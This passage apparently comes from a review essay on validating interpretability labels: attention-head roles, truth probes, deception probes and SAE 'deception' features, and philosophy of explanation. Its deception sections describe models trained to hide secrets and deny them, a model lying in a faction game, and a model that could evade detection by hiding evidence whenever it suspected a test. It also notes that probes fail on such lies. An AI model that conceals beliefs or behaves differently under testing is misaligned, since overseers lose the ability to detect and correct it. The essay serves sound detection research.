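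A label can also fail a simple check on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of sentence in another small model, Pythia-160M, and described head 6 in layer 2 as a previous-token head, which attends to the token immediately before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) checked this head on 150 texts from a large public collection and found that it gave the most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

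That is still far more than the roughly 1% expected if the head favoured one of a hundred earlier tokens at random. The head may attend to the previous token only in certain contexts, and Tigges and colleagues' sentences may have included many of them. In that case, the label needs a condition, such as "in sentences about giving", because without one a reader would expect the head to behave this way nearly always.

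Haklay and colleagues came across the problem while testing an automated researcher based on Claude Opus 4.1. The system designed its own experiments on heads that people had already labelled, and another model judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. They often did, but in several cases where they didn't, the published label seemed to be wrong. For example, some heads that researchers had called "value fetchers", for retrieving the contents of a box in a short puzzle, did not do so consistently.

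Agreement between a language model's labels and published ones is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the model may have read the papers and so is not an independent check on them. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues.

### Four tests of a role in time arithmetic

Most of these revisions came from testing a head on new text or separating it from similar heads. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks whether a head that passes several standard tests also passes a harder one. Quirke arranges four kinds of evidence as a ladder:

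- **Necessity:** removing the head damages the model's performance on a task.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Repair:** after the head has been removed, restoring its original output for the same prompt undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving its output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the original task there.

The study covers the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks are simple questions about arithmetic, dates, times, number comparison and properties of digits. In Qwen, the most striking case is time arithmetic, which involves finding the time some hours before or after a given time.

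Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged answers about times more than other answers. Removing the five that best fit this description lowered the natural log of the right answer's probability by 1.875, which multiplies the probability by about 0.15. The largest drop for any other type of question was 0.486, which multiplies the probability by about 0.62, so these heads matter more for times than for the other tasks.

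A probe on the five heads' outputs could also identify the type of question, with accuracy from 0.77 to 0.91 across Qwen's tasks. This is less specific than a label such as "time addition" would require, because a probe could tell time questions from date questions without telling addition from subtraction. Quirke's table of probe results gives no accuracy for telling addition from subtraction using the leading head, the first one in the first layer.

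Next, Quirke removed this leading head and restored its normal output at some tokens. Restoring it while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage, but restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. The head therefore contributes mainly before the model starts to answer. A researcher might reasonably conclude that it passes information about which calculation to perform to the rest of the model.

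Quirke tested this by moving the head's output from a question that required addition into a matched one that required subtraction. The log-probability of the answer to the addition question rose by 1.209, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. In a control, where the output came from a prompt that required the same calculation as the target, the corresponding rise was 1.338, or a factor of about 3.8. Wrong answers in a similar format also became more likely. The patch had therefore moved something general about the prompt, not addition in particular.

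Quirke's controls for the other heads gave similar results. Eight heads or groups of heads passed the repair test at the question and were then given the transfer test, but none transferred a calculation. Some had almost no effect (a change of 0.001 for a Mistral head involved in dates), while others moved the answer in the wrong direction or had no more effect than the controls.

A control could also undermine a label at an earlier stage. The leading head for arithmetic in Qwen looked specific to arithmetic at first, but on a larger set of questions, removing it caused errors in 9.2% of arithmetic answers and in up to 10% of answers to another type of question, mostly about times.

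### How strong are the negative results?

Quirke checked whether the method could detect a known success, since a transfer test that always fails is uninformative. The first check used a function vector in Qwen. Adding the vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task.

For the second check, Quirke trained three very small models to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of them, a compact direction in the activations encoded the choice of operation. Changing it made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two models had learned both operations perfectly but had no such direction, so they could not be used for the check.

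Neither success involved the kind of test that the attention heads failed. The function vector worked only when nothing in the prompt contradicted it, and the tiny model's direction was not the output of a single head. An attention head in a real model may still carry a calculation that the method can't detect, and Quirke accepts that the failures do not prove otherwise.

Quirke also ran the full transfer test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of three models and five types of task. Each type of task had only 25 questions, and the transfer results for individual heads have no complete set of confidence intervals. The difference between 1.209 and 1.338 shows no clear advantage for the supposed transfer of addition, but with this little data it doesn't show that the control worked better.

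Quirke also tested a direction rather than a single head. In Qwen, this direction distinguished addition from subtraction in longer calculations such as (a + b) × c. Adding it never made the model give the answer for the other operation, in 32 attempts to change addition to subtraction and 32 to do the reverse. The true success rate for each change could still be as high as 10.9% at 95% confidence, so a small effect is possible. For one of the two changes, adding the direction barely affected the model at all, which makes that result less informative.

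### Is transfer a fair test of every role?

Suppose a model containing an induction head processes a novel about Mrs Dalloway. At the second "Mrs", the head's output makes "Dalloway" more likely. If a researcher moved that output into a novel about Mrs Ramsay, the model would become more likely to write "Dalloway" there, which is the wrong name. This would not mean that induction had failed, because the head's role is to find the token that followed the current one last time. The procedure for doing that is in the head's weights, and the output contains only the result for one text. To test the role, a researcher should run the head on new text so that it computes a new result.

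The names "copy suppression" and "curve detection" also describe what a component does with its input, so the appropriate tests are new inputs and near misses. McDougall and colleagues' study of ordinary web text was a demanding test of this kind, as was the check on the previous-token head.

It is fair to ask for a transfer test when someone claims that a component's output carries content that other parts of the model can use, such as "this head tells the model to add". If the claim is right, the head's output should have some tendency to make the model add when it is moved into a similar prompt, and a stronger tendency than an output from a subtraction prompt. Without this test, a researcher has evidence that the head is involved in the calculation, but not that it selects which calculation the model does.

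Even for such claims, failure in one difficult setting shouldn't count as a refutation. A subtraction question contains words that indicate subtraction, and other heads can still attend to them after the patch, so the transferred output may carry the right content but be outweighed. Quirke's function vector, for example, could supply a task when the prompt left one open but could not override an explicit instruction. A fairer test would start with prompts that leave the task open and then add competing instructions.

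The leading head in Qwen's time arithmetic is also in the first layer, where it has access only to the tokens and their positions. It could pass on the word "after", but it is unlikely to contain a finished decision to add, so its failure to transfer one is weak evidence about heads in later layers.

A successful transfer test also has limits as evidence. Function-vector heads get their name from transferring a task from intact prompts to shuffled ones, but Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads' vectors can also carry over a French word or an opening bracket. To claim that an output means "opposite", researchers would have to transfer it across formats as well. For the Qwen head, a name that fits the evidence would be something like "needed while reading questions about time", which is less memorable than "time addition head" but doesn't imply an effect that Quirke looked for and did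 not find.

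## Do "truth" and "deception" name the same thing under different tests?

Researchers can test a label such as "induction head" or "curve detector" on new inputs. The labels "truth" and "deception" imply more, because a truth direction should track what the model itself takes to be true, and a deception feature should indicate that the model is saying something it takes to be false. No single experiment can check all of this, so researchers have measured both constructs in several ways.

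### The search for a truth direction

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that adding negated statements lowered accuracy on common facts from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

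An invented model with two activations illustrates how this can happen. The first activation registers truth. The second, which is twice as strong, registers whether the things mentioned go together, as Paris and France do. Both probes in the table are mean differences between true and false statements:

| Statement | Activations | Probe trained without "not": (1, 2) | Probe trained on all four: (1, 0) |
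|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | **−3** | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | **3** | −1 |

The first probe classifies all its training statements correctly but labels both negated statements incorrectly. The second makes no mistakes, because association no longer correlates with truth in its training data.

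Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested this kind of explanation and built datasets that could test it. They used short, uncontroversial statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, along with negated versions, and studied three Llama 2 models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain this. A classifier that saw only the words of the same training statements scored 0.49 on the statements about Spanish words, no better than guessing, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97.

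Marks and Tegmark also added their directions to a model's activations while it labelled Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. A direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.97 for the reverse change, from TRUE to FALSE.

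But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test, although it was a poor truth probe overall. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 for these translations, so the intervention can't fully separate them. Negated statements can separate them because the likely completion may be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not use their statements to distinguish being true from being commonly believed or easy to verify.

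### Do truth probes trained on different texts agree?

The answer depends partly on which layer of the model researchers examine. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the share of true–false pairs in which it rated the true statement higher, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranked every pair backwards. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements about cities scored almost 1 on new statements of the same kind and about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

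*Truth is Universal* (2024) attributed the trouble with negation to two directions, one for truth in general and one that flips when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the flipping direction dominated in early layers and faded later. The two were about equally strong at layer 12, the layer the earlier study had examined. The two directions therefore seem to be a stage in the model's processing rather than its final way of representing truth.

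*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and suggested that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar difference between models with numerical comparisons. Truth pointed in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in their 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction for both in the 70-billion-parameter model.

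Choosing better layers does not fully fix how probes transfer to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on these two-city statements scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also rotated the best direction by almost 90 degrees in many layers. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the change seems to come from the presence of a question rather than its wording.

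*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports even less agreement. Most pairs of probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were similar. These directions need not be orthogonal, since a cosine just below 0.5 is an angle of about 60 degrees, not 90. Poulis and colleagues point out that this line of work concerns whether the model's own answers are correct, not whether a statement it reads is true. Calling both directions "truth" therefore invites the jingle fallacy of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name.

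*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. It uses statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in an ethical sense (such as "I told the jury the correct information"). In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of dishonesty.

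One test was for sycophancy. The model answered a science question, then a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer asked the same question. If the model switched to the user's answer, Ying and colleagues counted the reply as a lie. The other test used the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Here they counted true statements as dishonest, because the user had asked for false ones.

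Both labels are debatable. A model that defers to someone with a PhD in mathematics may have changed its belief, in which case it is not lying. In the second test, a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user's request should have scored near 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes tracked neither reliably once the model was playing a dishonest person, which is a failure of transfer whichever definition of a lie is right.

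A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single kind of statement fails to find it. But joint training can also succeed without a general concept. If a model stored the truth of geographical statements in one activation and the honesty of its replies to experts in another, the direction (1, 1) would separate both datasets, though nothing in the model would correspond to truth in general. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of dishonesty. A better test would train a probe on all kinds of dishonesty but one, then try it on the one left out.

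They also found that the ordinary cosine similarity between probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while a version that gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary explained 98%. Two probes can therefore have low cosine similarity and still give nearly the same classifications.

Further training can change what a truth probe detects. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before chat training and 0.62 after it. A label tested on the base model would need testing again on the chat model.

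### Four standards for calling a state a belief

An auditor who uses a truth probe wants to know what the model believes, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to deserve the name. Like Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws, the standards predict what else should be the case if the label is right:

| Standard | What it predicts | How truth directions have done |
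|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe reads the right answer wherever the model should know it | Very well on simple facts, worse on counting and multi-step arithmetic |
| Coherence | Rewording a sentence leaves the reading unchanged, and "not" reverses it | Badly in early layers, much better in middle ones |
| Uniformity | The same direction works for every subject | Well across five kinds of truth, badly on sycophancy |
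| Use | The model relies on the state when it decides what to say | Well when labelling statements TRUE or FALSE, with weak and mixed results elsewhere |

Each standard comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. Accuracy can't distinguish truth from "true and easy to verify online", because researchers can only use statements whose answers they know. Coherence can be tested without known answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. However, "believed by most Westerners" could be about as coherent as truth.

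The uniformity requirement is partly practical. A model might track truth with a different direction for each subject, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. But investigators couldn't read those beliefs on a new subject without knowing which direction to use. If someone worked out in advance which of Ying and colleagues' directions applies to which kind of statement, the directions together could meet the requirement.

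The evidence is weakest for use. Asking a model to label a statement TRUE or FALSE is a narrow test, because a belief should also affect decisions that don't mention it. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should choose the newspaper. Ying and colleagues ran a slightly closer test by steering an 8-billion-parameter model while it answered factual questions. Steering with most of the specific truth directions made the right answer more likely, but on average it multiplied the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by only about 1.05. Steering with the general direction multiplied those odds by about 0.93, making the model slightly worse. This may be another case of the gap between reading and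 steering, but it leaves no good evidence that the model uses the general direction.

A model might also use the distinction between true and false statements for something other than forming beliefs. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict the text that followed. It therefore used the distinction, but in a way closer to judging how reliable a text is than to holding a belief about its subject.

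### Probes trained on instructed lying

Most deception probes learn from lies that a researcher asked for, since these are easy to produce in large numbers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical definition, in which a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested how far such probes generalise. One of their detectors was the Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed in 2025 and trained on true and false statements under honest and deceptive instructions. Its designers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms. After Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how the published code set the threshold, it caught 73.2%.

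The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on trivia questions that models answered falsely under many different instructions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest replies it clears. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something. One of them treats every user as a woman. It translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French with the feminine "contente", but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On the trained models, the probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

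That number slightly understates the probe's performance. The probe still gave a lie a higher score than an honest reply in 75% of pairs, so part of the fall comes from a threshold that no longer fits. Training is not the main explanation either, because the probe was again near chance when the researchers produced the secret about gender by instruction instead. The probe had learned to recognise false statements about the world, and denying a secret seems to be different enough that the probe fails to detect it.

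A second probe did better. It reads the model's activations as the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie in the last message?" It scored 0.85 on the instructed version of the gender secret, but its median on the trained models was 0.65, so in this case training does seem to have caused the drop. A language model that judged the hidden reasoning as well as the reply did best, at 0.82. It had an advantage, though, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs and had discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them.

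### Features labelled "deception"

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looked for the SAE features that changed most when researchers told a model to deceive instead of telling the truth. A few were almost always active under one instruction and silent under the other, and the study calls them "deception-associated". The evidence fits that label, but it would fit "has instructions to say false things" equally well, and a user who asks for a false statement and gets one has not been deceived.

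*The Secret Agenda* started from automatic labels. It had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which hiding its faction was an advantage, and the model lied about which side it was on. The study searched a public set of features for deception-related labels, including "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and turned each of these features fully up or down. Turning a feature down never stopped the lying.

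This is evidence that the labels don't name the cause of the model's lies. The labels may still describe the input correctly, because a feature can respond to texts about deception without contributing to the model's own lying. Other components may also have compensated for each change, as happens with some attention heads. The difference between responding to deception in a text and contributing to a lie would also affect an auditor's claim that a model internally regarded its own reply as deceptive, as Anthropic once concluded about a Claude model.

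Features with such labels can do better as a group. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a classifier built from 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". On new examples from the dataset it was trained on, it caught most lies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest replies. But with that many features, a classifier can give any one of them a weight of nearly zero or use it for something its label doesn't mention. If 1,598 randomly chosen features did clearly worse, that would be some evidence that the labels are informative.

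*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detectors trained on the ordinary activations of Gemma-2-27B with detectors trained on SAE features from the same model. The feature-based detectors did about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. The main exception was a dataset in which the truth could help someone do harm, where features improved some scores. The results show that the SAE kept the relevant information, but they can't show that features called "deception" are the ones that carry it, because the study didn't pick features by their labels.

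Two detectors with the same average accuracy can still disagree about particular texts. If each is right about 80 texts out of 100, they may make the same 20 mistakes and always agree, or make entirely different mistakes and disagree about 40 texts. To measure how well they agree, a researcher would have to run a deception probe and a set of "deception" features on the same replies and correlate their scores, as Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires. These studies did not make that comparison, so there is no good evidence yet that the probes and the labelled features measure the same thing.

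### Should behaviour come first?

Researchers list the things a belief does, search for an internal state that does them, and call that state a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this whole approach is too fragile. Herrmann and Levinstein's standards are one of their main examples of it.

Their central objection is that a state other than belief could meet all four standards. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A barrister may accept that a client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. Acceptance could meet the standards because it also guides what someone says, has to be fairly consistent, and can concern any subject. The difference is that belief follows the evidence and stays the same from one situation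 to the next, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by studying behaviour in many situations, varying the instructions, the tools a model can use and the conversation so far. They ask for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one study they describe, researchers asked models about a question such as banning single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the answers and the choices shifted after the models had read or argued about the subject. Friedman and Duede note that this result is useful even if the models have no beliefs at all.

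Friedman and Duede's objection counts against existing experiments more than against probes themselves. A researcher could raise the stakes, or supply new evidence, and record whether a truth probe's reading changes. Friedman and Duede accept that someone might design a dataset for such a test, though they consider that a research task in itself.

The same behaviour can have different causes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model may be lying, may have come to believe the claim, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. A model playing a character may also say it. Herrmann and Levinstein also doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, partly because researchers usually measure people's beliefs by paying them according to how accurate their stated beliefs are, and this method has no obvious equivalent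 for models.

The reply is convincing for a single answer but less so for behaviour across many tasks. The model's use of the feminine "contente" is behaviour, and is better evidence of a hidden belief than anything the model says about itself. Cooney and colleagues looked for beliefs mainly in the models' written reasoning, but they also used tasks like this translation to check that the beliefs held outside the training examples. The newer of their two base models acted on its trained belief about gender in 78% of unfamiliar tasks, and the older one in 60%. A model that other researchers had trained to treat users as women still assumed a man 23% of the time, so a detector that finds no lie when that model denies knowing the user's gender may be right.

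Friedman and Duede are therefore right about the order of work, because researchers must decide which replies are lies before they can score a deception probe, and so far they have decided mostly from behaviour, if that includes a model's written reasoning. But behavioural evidence is inadequate in the case that worries auditors most. A model that avoided every feminine ending, and any mention of gender in its reasoning, whenever it suspected a test would look just like a model with no belief about the user. Cooney and colleagues admit that this makes their method circular, since they can only build test cases from lies that show up somewhere, and a probe that passes has therefore been tested only on lies that researchers could already catch another way.

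## Can functional labels be joined to mechanistic explanations?

Even if researchers agreed on which of a chatbot's replies were lies, and found that feature 4217 was active during all of them, they still wouldn't know how the chatbot produces a lie. A functional explanation would describe the steps, such as recalling the truth, choosing to hide it and making up something else, without mentioning any part of the network. A mechanistic explanation would trace the heads, features and weights that produce the words, without mentioning lying. Labeling feature 4217 "deception" joins the two, because it implies that the feature carries out one of the steps. Philosophers have long argued about whether functional explanations of minds can be joined to mechanistic explanations of brains in this way, and much of their argument applies to interpretability labels.

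### Explaining a capacity by simpler capacities

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins describes functional analysis, which explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they work together. For example, a person who can't cook can still bake a cake by following a recipe, as long as each instruction calls only for ordinary abilities such as stirring. Some capacities can be explained without functional analysis. A cork rises in water because it weighs less than the water it displaces, and the law behind this explanation applies to every object.

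On an assembly line, each worker or machine performs one task, and the line can make the product because the tasks happen in the right order. A worker may be able to do many other things, but the worker's function includes only the abilities that help explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes two products, an ability may matter for one and not the other. Cummins therefore defines a function relative to an explanation. The function of component x in system s is to do F, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity C, if x can do F in s and the analysis adequately explains C partly by citing this ability. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, relative to the usual analysis of how blood carries food and oxygen round the body. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise plays no part in that analysis.

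By this definition, a label is incomplete unless it mentions the capacity it helps explain. Researchers first called one GPT-2 head a negative name mover and later a copy suppression head. Both names could be correct, the first relative to completing sentences about two people and the second relative to predicting ordinary text.

Some functional analyses are true but not worth having. Cummins sees little point in explaining the noise of the whole circulatory system by the noises of its parts, because the parts do much the same thing as the whole. An analysis is more interesting if the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain and different in type, so that the explanation depends mostly on how they are organised. The analysis of induction meets this standard fairly well, because attending to the token that followed the current one last time and making that token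 more likely are both simpler than continuing a repeated pattern. "The chatbot lied because its deception component was active" meets it badly, because it explains the chatbot's capacity to deceive by attributing the same capacity to one of its parts. A better analysis would mention simpler capacities, such as storing the right answer, registering a reason to hide it and suppressing it.

### Functional analyses as mechanism sketches

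Cummins compares functional analysis with a circuit diagram, whose symbols stand for anything with the right electrical capacities, whatever it is made of. In 2011, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that leaving out the physical details does not make functional analysis a separate kind of explanation. A mechanistic explanation of a capacity describes the parts that produce it, what each part does and how they are organised. A functional analysis leaves out some of this, so Piccinini and Craver call it a mechanism sketch, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in the structural details. Piccinini concludes in his blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* that psychology and neuroscience describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

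Sullivan (2016), in *Construct Stabilization and the Unity of the Mind-Brain Sciences*, illustrates this idea with spatial memory before arguing against it. In 1978, O'Keefe and Nadel described an internal navigation system that receives sensory information and feedback from the animal's movements, and passes information to a system that builds a map. This description doesn't mention the brain, but O'Keefe and Nadel also identified the map system with the hippocampus, where place cells fire when the animal is in a particular location. Other researchers added that NMDA receptors, which help neurons change the strength of their connections, must be active in one area of the hippocampus. Each discovery seems to fill in another part of the sketch.

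The details matter because a functional analysis can reproduce a system's behaviour using steps the system doesn't take. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (Weiskopf, 2011) describes the distinction that Craver and others make between how-possibly and how-actually models. A computer simulation of vision might get the right results by comparing and combining symbols, but this shows only how vision could work. A how-actually model describes the visual system's actual parts and activities. Nobody can tell which kind a model is by examining the model alone.

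### Is functional analysis a separate kind of explanation?

Many philosophers reject the claim that functional analyses are unfinished. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) recounts one of their examples, an experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of numbers and then said whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long whether the answer was yes or no. If they had stopped searching at a match, "yes" answers would have been faster on average, so Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list before they respond. This seems to explain the response times without any information about neurons.

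Rumana agrees that it explains why the times were equal rather than different. But a full explanation of one person's response on one occasion would have to include everything that affected it, including parts of the brain. Rumana thinks the deeper disagreement is about what a task is. If a task is just whatever a mechanism does, a functional analysis of the task is plausibly a sketch of the mechanism. But if a task is a situation in which some responses are correct and others are not, whoever or whatever responds, then functional analysis describes something that no amount of detail about the mechanism would supply.

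A reader's comment under *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* gives another example. Newell and Simon could predict with about 90% accuracy how people would work through puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and the commenter finds it hard to believe that such a successful analysis explains nothing. But accurate prediction is weaker evidence of explanation than it seems, because a probe can predict a network's output very well and still mispredict the effect of an edit.

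Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, presents a dilemma. A description that fits many systems must leave out the details that differ between them. If good mechanistic explanations should be general, a functional analysis may have good reason to leave out structural detail, and it is unfair to call it unsatisfactory for doing so. If they need not be general, functional analysis has a different aim and is not a kind of mechanistic explanation. Labels involve the same trade-off. "Induction head" fits heads in many models, while a complete list of one head's weights fits only that head.

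*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects to how Piccinini and Craver support their claim. They argue that psychologists ought to back up their analyses with evidence about structure, but this can't establish what functional analyses already are. A record of psychologists gradually replacing functional terms with names for neural structures would be better evidence. The article also points out that some analyses assign every simpler capacity to the whole person. In an analysis of cooking, for example, the whole person reads the recipe and stirs.

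Feest (2003), in *Functional Analysis and the Autonomy of Psychology*, distinguishes discovery from explanation. Psychologists may use knowledge of the brain to identify the mind's functional components, but their finished explanation does not have to include that knowledge.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that every functional analysis is an unfinished mechanistic explanation, but researchers still need to justify their labels. A researcher can say that a model adds two numbers and then adds a third without claiming anything about its parts. Calling a particular head "the addition head" does make a claim about a part, and that claim may be false.

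### Sullivan's objection

Sullivan doesn't argue that functional and mechanistic explanations can never be joined. Her objection is that the way researchers currently work doesn't lead there:

1. Two explanations can be joined only if the terms they share refer to roughly the same thing in both.
2. This requires stable constructs. Researchers have to agree on how to define a capacity, which tasks are best for studying it, and when two tasks measure the same one.
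3. Laboratories use different tasks under the same name, and they don't coordinate consistently enough to reach that agreement.
4. Research is therefore not on course to join the explanations.

The requirement that both sciences' terms refer to the same thing comes from an older debate about whether one science can be reduced to another. The standard example of a successful reduction is the temperature of a gas, which physicists identified with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. If "spatial memory" means one thing to a psychologist and another to a neuroscientist, then someone who adds the neuroscientist's details to the psychologist's analysis is no longer explaining the same thing. Sullivan calls this elimination and replacement rather than integration.

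Her main evidence for the third step comes from mazes. In the Morris water maze, a rat has to swim to a platform hidden under the surface. In the elevated T-maze, it walks along a raised track and chooses between two arms. Researchers use both to study spatial memory, although the two tasks give the rat very different information and require very different behavior. Morris himself has described even the water maze as a family of procedures rather than a single task.

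Morris designed the water maze to isolate place learning, the ability to find a hidden target without nearby cues, and his early results suggested that it did. But in 1990 Eichenbaum, Stewart and Morris reported that rats with damage to the hippocampus could still succeed in it. In 1995 Bannerman and colleagues, including Morris, found that blocking NMDA receptors probably disrupts both spatial and non-spatial parts of learning the maze. So it is unclear what we explain by saying that these receptors belong to the mechanism of "spatial memory", because they may be necessary for something else that the maze requires.

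Interpretability researchers have run into the same problem with "in-context learning". Its two usual measures depend on different attention heads, so the heads that matter for one measure don't explain the other.

Sullivan admits that her facts are only suggestive, because a proper answer would have to examine one construct at a time. Researchers can also discover the problem, as some did with the water maze by asking which abilities it requires and testing for them separately. Many laboratories that use the maze to study cells and molecules had no reason to do this. The argument therefore doesn't rule out integration, but a long list of findings about "spatial memory" is not evidence of integration until someone has checked that the findings concern the same capacity.

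### Is it a fault to have many tests?

The variety of tasks may be a strength. Atanasova (2015), in *Validating Animal Models*, defends it against Sullivan's earlier work, which had described experimental neurobiology as in crisis. Sullivan argued that experiments are easiest to repeat in simple conditions, but their results apply elsewhere only if the experimental conditions resemble the complicated natural world. Laboratories that put repeatability first would then learn mostly about what happens in laboratories. Sullivan proposed making experiments more natural in a planned series of steps.

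Atanasova replies that this would require laboratories to standardise their procedures, and they could then all repeat the same mistake. She also points out that a more natural cage makes a laboratory rat more like a wild rat, not more like a human. In her view, neurobiologists validate their experiments by calibration, which means checking that an experiment reproduces known effects before using it to discover new ones.

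One of her examples is a study in which Warnick and colleagues isolated young chicks from their companions. The chicks cried a lot for the first few minutes, which the researchers took to resemble anxiety. After about 20 to 25 minutes, the rate of crying had fallen by half and stayed fairly steady, which they took to resemble depression. They then tested three antidepressants and two drugs that reduce anxiety in people. All but one of the drugs reduced the early crying. The exception, as expected, was an antidepressant already known not to help with a similar kind of panic in people. All three antidepressants increased the later crying, as the researchers had predicted for a treatment that relieves despair.

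This is a good defence of using many tests, but the chick experiment had two advantages that tests of deception lack. First, Warnick and colleagues already knew which drugs work in people. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a set of models that researchers have trained to hide something, and nobody knows how closely those models resemble one that learned to deceive without such training. Second, one team ran all the comparisons, so it could see whether the results converged. Researchers rarely compare deception probes and "deception" features in this way. Without that comparison, a new method doesn't make the construct more stable, and may only add another thing called "deception".

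### Can mechanisms settle what the terms mean?

One possible reply to Sullivan is that constructs don't have to be stable at the start, because discoveries about mechanisms can correct them. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe how this works. If two tasks seem to measure one capacity but engage different mechanisms, researchers can split the capacity in two. For instance, memorising a list of words and recalling a childhood experience both count as remembering, but they activate partly different brain regions. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, got the right answers by watching the questioner's unconscious movements, a mechanism that doesn't deserve the name "arithmetic".

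Although Craver is also one of the two philosophers who proposed the mechanism-sketch view, this later article warns against relying on mechanisms alone. It identifies three problems, each leading to another.

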